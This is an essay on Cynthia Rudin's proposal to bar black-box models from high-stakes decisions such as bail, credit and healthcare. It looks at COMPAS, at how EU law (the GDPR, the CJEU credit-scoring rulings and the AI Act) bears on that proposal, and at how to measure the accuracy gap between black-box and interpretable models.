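# Requiring interpretable models in high-stakes decisions when black boxes are more accurate

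## What the proposal says and what it depends on

An interpretability mandate is a legal rule requiring that certain decisions use an interpretable model. A model is a formula or program that turns facts about a case into a prediction. It is interpretable if its designers have restricted it to a form that people can follow from the facts to the prediction, such as a short points score or a list of rules. A model that people cannot follow is a black box. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed such a mandate in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019). High-stakes decisions are those that deeply affect someone's life, such as decisions about bail, parole, home loans or medical treatment. Rudin would bar black boxes from these decisions wherever an interpretable model predicts equally well,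 and much of her argument is that such a model usually exists.

### A secret score and three rules

Her main example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score that courts across the United States use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will offend again. Its vendor, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the formula secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reconstructed what they could of it from the documentation. The company collects 137 variables through a questionnaire and condenses them into subscales, such as substance abuse. It then combines the subscales with the person's current age and age at first offence, and converts the total into a number from 1 to 10.

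Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, asked whether a transparent model could do as well. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches through lists of if-then rules for the best balance between few errors and few rules, and proves that no other list built from the same conditions strikes that balance better on the training data. From the records of Broward County, Florida, it produced this:

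- If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict a new offence within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new offence.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new offence.
- Otherwise, predict none.

Angelino and colleagues tested the method on 6,907 people who had received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014, and counted a new charge within two years as reoffending. They built a list on nine-tenths of the records, tested it on the remaining tenth, and did this ten times with a different tenth held out. The ten lists were closely similar, with slightly different age bands, and were right 66.5% of the time on average. That average is not the accuracy of the exact list above. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. Both figures had a standard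 deviation of nearly two percentage points across the ten trials, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either method is more accurate. Rudin reports that the two had similar rates of false alarms and of missed reoffenders. Both raised false alarms more often about black defendants than about white ones.

Neither COMPAS nor the three-rule list is a good predictor, since both are wrong about one person in three. Angelino and colleagues do not advocate using these particular lists. But if three rules do as well as COMPAS, it is hard to see what a court gains by accepting COMPAS's secrecy.

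The company equivant disputes the figure of 137 variables. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to an article of January 2018, it argues that most of the items assess a person's needs and that the risk assessment "has six inputs only". Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the items. Both counts could be right, since one input can be a subscale that combines a dozen answers. The count of 26 weakens Rudin's argument about typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain a mistake, but only about 23% will contain one among the 26 used in the score. This is little help to defendants, who still cannot find out how the company weighs those 26.

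### Black boxes, explanations and kinds of data

Rudin uses "black box" for two kinds of model. Some are too complicated for anyone to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be. Others, such as COMPAS, are black boxes because their owners keep them secret. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it. A rule should treat the two kinds separately, because publishing a complicated model doesn't make it comprehensible. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, so its failure to beat three rules is weak evidence about what a court would lose by giving up a complicated model. Better evidence comes from a less famous part of the same experiment, in which Angelino and colleagues ran random forests (which pool the votes of many decision trees) and other standard methods on the Broward County data and found no statistically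 significant difference in accuracy.

Rudin objects to keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces afterwards, because the account may not match what the model computed. She argues that an explanation that always matched would make the black box unnecessary, while one that matches nine times in ten is wrong one time in ten, and nobody knows which times. Her example is again COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica assumed the wrong shape for the effect of age, and that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and record. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the COMPAS formula.

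Rudin thinks interpretability can have no all-purpose definition, because what people find useful and can follow varies by domain. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model only as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier to understand. What counts as interpretable depends heavily on the type of data. Tabular data come in rows and columns whose entries mean something on their own, such as age or number of past strokes, and for these people usually want a model with few terms. Raw data include images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own. An image classifier that used only five pixels would be very short, but it wouldn't help anyone understand its predictions. For images, Rudin prefers neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts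 of known ones, such as a bird's head with a typical head of its species, and add up the similarities.

Flexibility in defining "interpretable" is sensible in research but awkward in law, because whoever sets the definition decides which models enter the comparison, and therefore how far the best of them trails the black box. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that he was probably counting only linear models and the decision trees of the 1980s as simple. She also counts trees optimised by modern computers, and additive models, which can show, for example, risk falling steeply with age and then levelling off. The same data could therefore show an accuracy gap under his definition and none under hers.

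### Two proposals, and a narrower one for the Senate

The stronger of Rudin's two proposals would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when there is an interpretable model with "the same level of performance". A company that sold one anyway would be accountable, and she suggests that the sale could count as a form of false advertising. She expects the rule to end the sale of recidivism models and possibly of credit-scoring models. She also warns that the rule, "applied too broadly", could reduce industry's involvement in areas where machine learning might do some good, since firms profit from keeping their models secret.

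Rudin's weaker proposal would allow black boxes but require any organisation that introduces one to report how accurate interpretable methods are. She thinks this might have much the same effect as a ban, because the organisation would have to try interpretable methods with some care or risk criticism, and outsiders could judge whether the claimed gain in accuracy was worthwhile. Reporting would still be useful when the gain is real, an advantage she does not dwell on.

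Five years later Rudin took the stronger proposal to the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, was holding a series of meetings on AI policy. The seventh, on 29 November 2023, dealt with transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023) names Rudin among the invited speakers. The session was closed to the public, but the same article reports that Schumer shared position papers from all the participants.

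In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin tells regulators that very complex models benefit raw-data problems, including computer vision, speech recognition and language generation, but not tabular problems with uncertain outcomes, such as whether a released prisoner will commit a crime. Her example of what works for tabular problems is 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizure in critically ill patients. Neurologists give points for what they read in measurements of the patient's brain, add them up and look up the risk in a small table. Rudin's rule applies only to tabular data with uncertain outcomes, where she would allow no black box for a high-stakes decision "unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed for this task". She says the rule should cover at least bail and parole, home loans and "a multitude of healthcare decisions".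 She would allow exceptions where the model is 100% accurate or where people can easily check the result.

Those exceptions are narrower than they seem. No model is 100% accurate when the outcome is uncertain, so the first can hardly ever apply to the problems the rule covers. The second doesn't help a judge at a bail hearing, who cannot easily check whether the defendant will reoffend. The exceptions make better sense for images. Rudin and colleagues had illustrated the same idea with scans in 2021, using the examples of a perfectly reliable finding that a mammogram shows no lesion and a tracing of the heart's chambers that a person can correct afterwards. Neither exception helps a hospital whose black box for tabular data is somewhat more accurate than any interpretable model, so that hospital has to rely on the words "equally accurate".

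### If the black box really is better

Rudin does not expect black boxes to be more accurate often, and her 2025 paper explains why. Where outcomes are partly random, a complicated model generalises poorly because some of the detail it has learned is noise. Analysts then have to use simpler families of models, in which a large share of the candidates perform about equally well. Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. Some of these models are likely to be ones that people can read. The argument requires enough noise, and simple functions that can closely approximate the complicated ones. Rudin claims the result for most noisy tabular problems but not all, and a regulator cannot identify the exceptions just from the fact that the data are tabular.

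The accuracy gap is the accuracy of the best available black box minus that of the best available interpretable model on the same task. It is sometimes above zero. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box correctly ranked 917 of every 1,000 pairs of cases by risk, and an interpretable additive model correctly ranked 900. Read literally, the stronger proposal forbids the black box if the gap is zero or less and permits it if the gap is above zero, however small. If the Broward County results had been reversed, with COMPAS at 66.5% and the rule lists at 66.0%, the courts could have kept COMPAS, despite its secrecy, because of a half-point difference that is well within the noise.

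By "equally accurate", Rudin surely means "nearly as accurate", and any sensible regulator would read the rule that way. But under that reading, somebody has to settle three things that her wording leaves open.

**Should the law insist on interpretability when it reduces accuracy?** The literal rule requires an interpretable model only when it is as accurate as the black box, but several of Rudin's reasons for wanting interpretability also apply when it is less accurate. COMPAS, for instance, ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who could see the formula would know to allow for that. If this benefit justifies a ban when the models are equally accurate, it presumably still counts for something when the black box is a tenth of a point better. But people whom the less accurate model gets wrong may spend months in jail or miss a treatment. Rudin's own methods already accept a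 small loss of accuracy. For the Broward County lists, CORELS would add a rule only if it cut the error on the training data by at least half a percentage point. This is partly because a shorter list may do just as well on new cases, but Rudin and colleagues also write that they might accept a slightly worse solution to get a more useful model. A mandate may also rule out tasks that an interpretable model cannot do at all, such as drafting a letter, which is beyond any points score.

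The rule needs a margin, the smallest accuracy gap that would let a deployer use a black box. A margin of zero is the literal rule, under which any gap is enough, and a very large margin amounts to an outright ban on black boxes. Between those extremes, the choice depends on how errors affect people. Putting seventeen more pairs per thousand in the right order might justify a black box in an intensive care unit but not a secret formula in a bail court.

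Rudin's two wordings of the rule are logically equivalent but suggest different answers about who bears the burden of proof. The 2018 version forbids a black box when an equally good interpretable model exists, so a regulator or a defendant might have to produce one. The Senate version forbids a black box unless no such model can be constructed, which suggests that the deployer would have to prove that none can be. CORELS can supply part of that proof, because it certifies that no rule list of a given kind does better on the training data than the one it finds. The certificate does not cover points scores, additive models or any interpretable form that nobody has tried yet.

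## What European law requires today

European Union law does not require interpretable models. Neither the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, nor the AI Act of 2024 forbids a black box just because an interpretable model would do as well, or requires anyone to compare the two. EU law does give people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, whatever kind of model produced them. How close this right comes to Rudin's rule depends on what counts as an adequate explanation, which the EU's highest court has had to decide in disputes over consumer credit.

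### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

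Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation that makes such decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to tell them the significance and likely consequences for them. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. The wording is the same in all three. Under Article 13 the organisation has to supply the information when it collects the data, before it has decided anything, so it was possible to argue that the same words in Article 15 required only a general description of the system, without reasons for any particular decision.

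In the GDPR, the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no rights on their own, so lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, opinion had moved in favour of one by the time the AI Act was close to adoption. It cited Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who thought Article 15 covered both the method of calculation and the reasons for a certain result.

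Rudin's leading examples, bail and parole, mostly fall outside the GDPR because a separate directive (2016/680) governs how authorities use personal data to prosecute crimes and carry out sentences. The GDPR does cover home loans, another of her examples.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

A lender often buys a score from a credit agency and then makes its own decision, so each can refer a disappointed applicant to the other. For example, a lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to reveal the elements of the calculation or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the decisions.

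OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018, lost, and appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA could decline to explain because it had not made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

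In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22. The article applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The effect on OQ was significant because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. An agency therefore makes an automated decision whenever its client "draws strongly" on the score.

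The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany's credit scoring statute provided an exception, which the German court seriously doubted.

The ruling's reach is less certain because it depends heavily on the finding about "almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, noted that a score is not obviously a decision and that the CJEU had relied on the German court's description to settle the point. A lender whose staff often approve people with low scores would have a good argument that it does not draw strongly on the scores. If a court applied the same reasoning to COMPAS, the outcome would depend on how often judges depart from the score.

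Under the judgment, where national law authorises automated decisions, the safeguards must include "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and measures to minimise the risk of errors. A campaigner might argue that an opaque procedure is never appropriate, but a lender could reply at least as convincingly that giving up its more accurate model would increase errors. The CJEU did not say which consideration takes priority, so this passage is a weak basis for requiring interpretable models. It may even favour the black box where that model really is more accurate.

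### A phone contract for ten euros a month

After SCHUFA established who must explain a score, a dispute over a mobile phone contract in Austria established what the explanation must contain. The operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit inadequate. The data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency pleaded trade secrecy in court and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, which the Austrian court thought too little for her to understand the score.

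Winning did not get CK an explanation. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had disclosed nothing further. CK went to the Vienna administrative court, and that court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's answer was close to full disclosure:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
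- the mathematical formula;
- the value that she had received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check what it told her. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had given her, including a score, showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay 10 euros a month.

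In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". A person can require the organisation to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a particular result. The court reasoned that people can't properly use their Article 22 right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The ruling largely ended the old argument about recital 71.

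The court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the test, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. It also quoted official guidelines under which an organisation need not disclose its full algorithm. But an organisation whose calculations are hard to follow still has to describe them so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how it used them. The press release isn't binding, but the words "procedure and principles" seem to require this too.

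The CJEU held that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This leaves the matter to the national judge. It does not oblige organisations to explain decisions this way or guarantee that such an explanation will always be enough. The CJEU added that if the assessment sent to the phone operator did differ from the one CK had received, the agency would have to explain the difference.

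An organisation that claims trade secrecy must now show the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting it may see. Austrian law had, as a general rule, denied access where it would expose a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this because the interests must be weighed case by case, and it reiterated that the person should not be refused all information. The ruling matters most for models that, like COMPAS, may be black boxes only because they are kept secret. A credit agency with such a model can no longer withhold its formula from a European regulator just by calling it a trade secret, although it may still be able to withhold it from the people it scores.

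### What a points score and a boosted-tree model would have to supply

The CJEU set one test for all models, but some models pass it far more easily than others. Suppose a lender uses a points score with three factors and approves anyone who has at least 50 points. An applicant gets 20 points for income, 15 for time in her job and 10 for her payment record, because she missed two payments last year. Her total is 45, so the lender refuses. If she had missed only one payment, she would have received 15 points for her payment record and been approved. The lender can print the whole procedure on a single page with her points beside each factor. Giving her a complex formula would fail the test, but a table this small, with a sentence or two of introduction, would probably be a sufficient explanation.

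Now suppose the lender uses boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. With 500 trees of four levels, the model can contain 7,500 yes-or-no questions about an applicant. Printing them would be the kind of disclosure that the CJEU ruled insufficient. The lender would have to list the data it used, describe in general terms how the model uses them, and perhaps run the model again with altered data. If her estimated risk of default is 12% with two missed payments and 9% with one, and the lender's limit is 10%, the lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment.

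| What the applicant needs to know | Points score | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Which of her data the lender used | The three factors in the table | A list of inputs, which may be long |
| How the lender used them | The table, with her points filled in | A summary that somebody has to write and that may be inaccurate |
| What would have changed the result | She can work out any change herself | The lender reruns the model for the changes it selects |
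| Whether the explanation is true | She can add up the points | Somebody needs access to the model |

The statement about one missed payment is as reliable for the boosted trees as for the points score, since in both cases it comes from the model that made the decision. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to the summary but not to this statement. If the lender bases the summary on a simpler model that imitates the boosted trees, and the imitation is wrong about this applicant, the lender has described a procedure that it did not apply to her. That looks like a breach, given the word "actually" in the CJEU's test, but it would be hard to detect. CK had grounds for suspicion only because she had received a good score, which was at odds with the refusal.

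Telling a refused applicant which changes to her data would have led to approval has a different weakness. Many changes might have reversed the refusal, and the lender chooses which to mention. In a boosted-tree model, the effect of a missed payment can also depend on income, age or anything else in the data, so a change that would have helped her might make no difference to her neighbour. She learns what to fix before she applies again, but much less about whether the lender's general policy is fair, which may be what she wants to contest.

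The practical effect of the judgment will depend on how much explanation national courts require. A lender can show how different data would have changed the result for any model it can run twice. If courts accept that, the GDPR will have little influence on the choice of model. If they also require a faithful account of the procedure and principles, a lender using boosted trees will run a legal risk that a lender using a points score avoids. The size of the accuracy gap between the models would not change that risk, because the right to an explanation does not depend on it.

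### The AI Act's duties of transparency and oversight

The AI Act places duties on companies that develop AI systems (providers) and organisations that use them (deployers). Its most demanding rules concern systems it classes as high-risk, many of which Annex III lists by use. Point 5 of the annex includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and healthcare, and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection (McCann FitzGerald, *Essential Services Spotlight*). AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk under Annex I.

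Article 13 of the amended AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The rest of the article makes it difficult to read this as an interpretability mandate, though a duty about how the system itself is designed is the likeliest basis for one in EU law. Providers owe "an appropriate type and degree" of transparency. The instructions for use must describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful high-risk systems have no such capacity.

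*Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override it. They are to interpret the output with the help of "the interpretation tools and methods available", which seems to mean post-hoc explanations. A provider could therefore sell a black box with an explanation tool and credibly argue that it had complied. Both articles protect the people being scored only indirectly, because they require the provider to inform the deployer but not the loan applicant.

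However, Article 13 would be a convenient place to add Rudin's weaker proposal, a duty to report how accurate interpretable methods are. It already requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Legislators could require providers to include the accuracy of the best interpretable model they tried.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are that technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late. Sources differ on when the EU adopted the regulation. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, approved the text on 29 June, and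 the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, its official date. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new date, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the deadline, later units of the same design are also exempt. A provider that starts selling a black box for credit scoring before December 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private lenders indefinitely, as long as the design stays the same. How far the exemption extends will depend largely on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in its design.

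### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 of the Act also gives affected people the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most Annex III systems, where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer looked at a score and then used some judgement. Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, so a case like CK's would remain a GDPR case.

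The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation under Article 86 must let consumers recognise a violation of their rights, and should disclose details including the system's purpose and the specific data used. That is a reasonable reading, but Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer might try to comply by explaining less about how the model works than the CJEU requires under the GDPR.

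On the wording of the amended Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The 2026 regulation does not amend Article 86, since its list of amendments goes from Article 77 straight to Article 95. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is unchanged, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date for the article itself.

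It is much less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. It applies to "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which makes those systems high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that the annex already lists the systems, and that the legislature chose to postpone the duties in Chapter III but not this remedy.

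The new rule for existing systems is, I think one must say, the bigger obstacle.

The Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems placed on the market before December 2027 only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. Read literally, this means Article 86 does not apply to any system in use today unless its design changes significantly. The accompanying recital refers to giving providers time to comply, which supports a narrower reading, but until a court rules, drafters of a mandate cannot safely rely on Article 86 to fill a gap.

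### Pending changes to the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package that included both the postponement of the AI Act's duties and amendments to the GDPR. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the legislature split off the AI provisions and rushed them through before the August deadline, while the GDPR amendments stayed under negotiation. The Commission's proposal would widen Article 22's contract exception by letting a company automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it.

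The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The Council now enters negotiations with Parliament and the Commission. It wants to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Its mandate is document ST 14756/2026, which anyone drafting a rule that relies on Article 22 should check for changes to the article. For now, the article's current wording and both credit-scoring judgments stand.

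### Two rulings against self-learning systems

Outside credit scoring, two courts have come closer to banning opaque models. In June 2022, in case C-817/19, the CJEU considered the directive under which member states screen air passengers' records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The directive allows checks against criteria set in advance. The court held that this rules out machine-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It was also concerned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may have no effective way to challenge the result in court.

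France's Constitutional Council had taken a similar position in decision 2018-765 DC, on a law that allowed public authorities to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The Council held that an authority must control its algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. An authority therefore may not base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

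Both prohibitions are aimed at models that alter themselves, which is a different property from being hard to understand. Boosted trees that a lender trains once and changes only when somebody approves a new version do not revise their own rules, though the CJEU's concern about opacity applies to them as well. A points score that adjusted its own weights every night would be easy to read but would still violate both rulings. A drafter who wants to borrow from the rulings should work from their exact wording and decide first whether the aim is to keep people in control of changes to a model or to let people understand it. Neither prohibition has an exception for more accurate models, so the courts did not need to measure an accuracy gap, but applying a rule like Rudin's would require measuring it.

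## How to measure the accuracy gap

The size of an accuracy gap depends partly on choices that analysts make before they fit any model, such as what to count as an error and how hard to look for a good interpretable model. A regulator can limit those choices by requiring five steps in a set order:

1. Fix the decision and the outcome that the models must predict.
2. Write down which forms of model count as interpretable.
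3. Fit the best model of each kind.
4. Test both on the same cases, none of which the analysts used in building either model.
5. Report the difference together with its uncertainty.

### Fixing the decision and the outcome

Outcomes can often be defined in more than one way. Lenders commonly treat a customer as having defaulted after three months of arrears, but Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, points out that four months might be more useful if economic conditions changed. A black box could be more accurate than an interpretable model under one definition but less accurate under the other, so a lender that chooses the definition after seeing the results can pick whichever favours its model.

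Analysts must also list what the decision-maker will know when making the decision. Otherwise a model may rely on facts that exist only because the outcome has already happened, a fault called leakage. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey of 442,067 respondents. Given one person who had had a heart attack and one who had not, every model ranked the first as more likely to have had one about 89% of the time. But the inputs included an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which may have resulted from the heart attack. Without those two inputs, every model fell to about 84%.

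Leakage inflated all ten scores about equally in that survey, so it barely changed the gaps between them. But leakage can also create a gap. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found errors in four. These were the only four that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression, a much older method that adds up weighted inputs. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three of them. In the fourth, it fell from 14 pairs in every 100 to 1 in every 100.

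The evaluation needs to specify the decision as well as the outcome, because a model's accuracy differs from the accuracy of the people who use it. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues that giving up some accuracy in the model need not make decisions less accurate and can even improve them. For instance, a judge who can see what a score leaves out can take it into account. The five steps measure the gap between models, so when a person makes the final decision, measuring the gap in decision accuracy requires a trial with people in that role.

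### A definition that inspectors can check

A statute has to define "interpretable" so that companies know before they build a model whether it will qualify, and two inspectors who examine the same model should reach the same answer. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which people can follow how all the variables work together to models with only a light constraint on their form, and a legislature has to draw a line somewhere along it.

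*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) leaves "interpretable" undefined and assumes only that somebody can judge whether each model is interpretable. Two of the paper's conditions on that judgement would suit a statute. First, the judgement may depend on the task and the audience but not on the training data, so nobody can adjust it to fit the results. Second, it applies to the model as written, since the same function can be easy to read in one form and unreadable in another.

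The easiest definition of interpretability to check is a limit on size, such as ten rules or terms, because an inspector only has to count. It is also easy to evade. A company can pack a dozen conditions into one rule, or sell a points score with three terms, one of which is the output of a secret model. Sizes also aren't comparable across types of model. A points score with five terms involves five questions, while a decision tree with five levels can contain 31. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods and concluded that there is no consistent, objective way to rank such different types by interpretability. One of the 16, k-nearest neighbours, predicts by looking up the most similar past cases, so it has no rules or terms to count.

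Two models of the same form and size may not be equally easy to follow. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) describes two decision trees that sort irises by species. Each has three questions and misclassifies two flowers. In one tree, the first question already sorts the flowers fairly well, and the later questions refine the answer. In the second tree, the first question leaves many flowers in the wrong group until the reader has worked through the rest.

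A size limit can also exclude models that serve people well. Rudin gives the example of a lender with hundreds of possible grounds for refusing a loan, any one of which is enough. The full list is long, but each refused applicant needs to see only one ground, which fully explains the refusal.

Another option is to require monotonicity, meaning that the prediction may move in only one direction as a certain input rises. An extra missed payment, for instance, could then never lower someone's estimated risk of default. This rules out some absurd results, and developers can build it into many kinds of model. But it does little to make a model easier to understand, and Rudin places such models at the lightly constrained end of her spectrum. A lender could make its 500 boosted trees monotone in every input and still have 7,500 questions that nobody can follow. Monotonicity is worth requiring alongside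 a definition of interpretability, but it cannot replace one.

*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a stricter test for rules that decide which customers receive a promotion. The rule must be transparent (its logic is easy to parse), complete (the explanation is the whole rule, not a summary), and conversational (a sales representative could say it aloud). In practice, Zhang limits the rule to one sentence of at most five clauses. For example, a rule could target customers who live in Chicago and have not bought anything for thirty days.

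The weak point is that a clause can refer to the output of a black box. A company could write "target the customer if her predicted response exceeds the cost" and calculate the predicted response with a neural network. Zhang rejects such a sentence as opaque, on the assumption that every column of the data is itself comprehensible. A statute would have to make that a requirement. Zhang also lets "exclusive or" join clauses, so a sentence with five clauses could select customers for whom an odd number of the five are true. It would be short and complete, but hardly anyone could say what the company was looking for.

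A workable definition would probably combine several of these ideas. It could list the permitted forms for each kind of decision and cap the number of conditions in each form. It could also require every input to be either a recorded fact or the result of a published calculation that itself meets the definition, and count that calculation's conditions towards the cap. This would prevent developers from using a score with a hidden calculation as an input. A closed list would exclude new interpretable forms, so the legislature should let a regulator add to it.

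### How a limit on form changes the error

Once the definition is in place, fitting an interpretable model means looking for low error within a restricted form. Rudin writes the problem for rule lists and decision trees as choosing the model that minimises

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

where size is the number of rules, or of final branches in a tree. The number λ (lambda) is the amount of training error that the analyst would accept in order to make the model one rule shorter. For the Broward County lists it was 0.005, or half a percentage point.

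Suppose a list of three rules is wrong on 30% of training cases and a list of six is wrong on 28%. With a penalty λ of 0.01 per rule, the totals are 0.33 and 0.34, so the analyst picks the shorter list. With λ at 0.005, they are 0.315 and 0.31, so the analyst picks the longer list, which is two points more accurate on the training cases. A company that wants to keep its black box could widen the gap by choosing a large λ. It is safer for the requirement to cap the model's size and let the analyst seek the highest accuracy on new cases under that cap.

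Bertsimas and colleagues put the problem in this second way. They minimise a model's error, c(m), subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ, where L(m) measures how hard the model is to interpret and ℓ is the limit. Solving this for every limit gives a curve of the lowest achievable error at each level of interpretability. In their small example, a formula predicts a child's age from height and weight. The mean squared error is 0.25 with both inputs, 0.42 with the better one alone, and 2.04 with neither. Going from two terms to one therefore adds 0.17 to the error, and removing the last term adds another 1.62. A regulator could ask for the same curve at, say, five, ten and twenty terms to see whether relaxing the cap slightly would close most of the gap.

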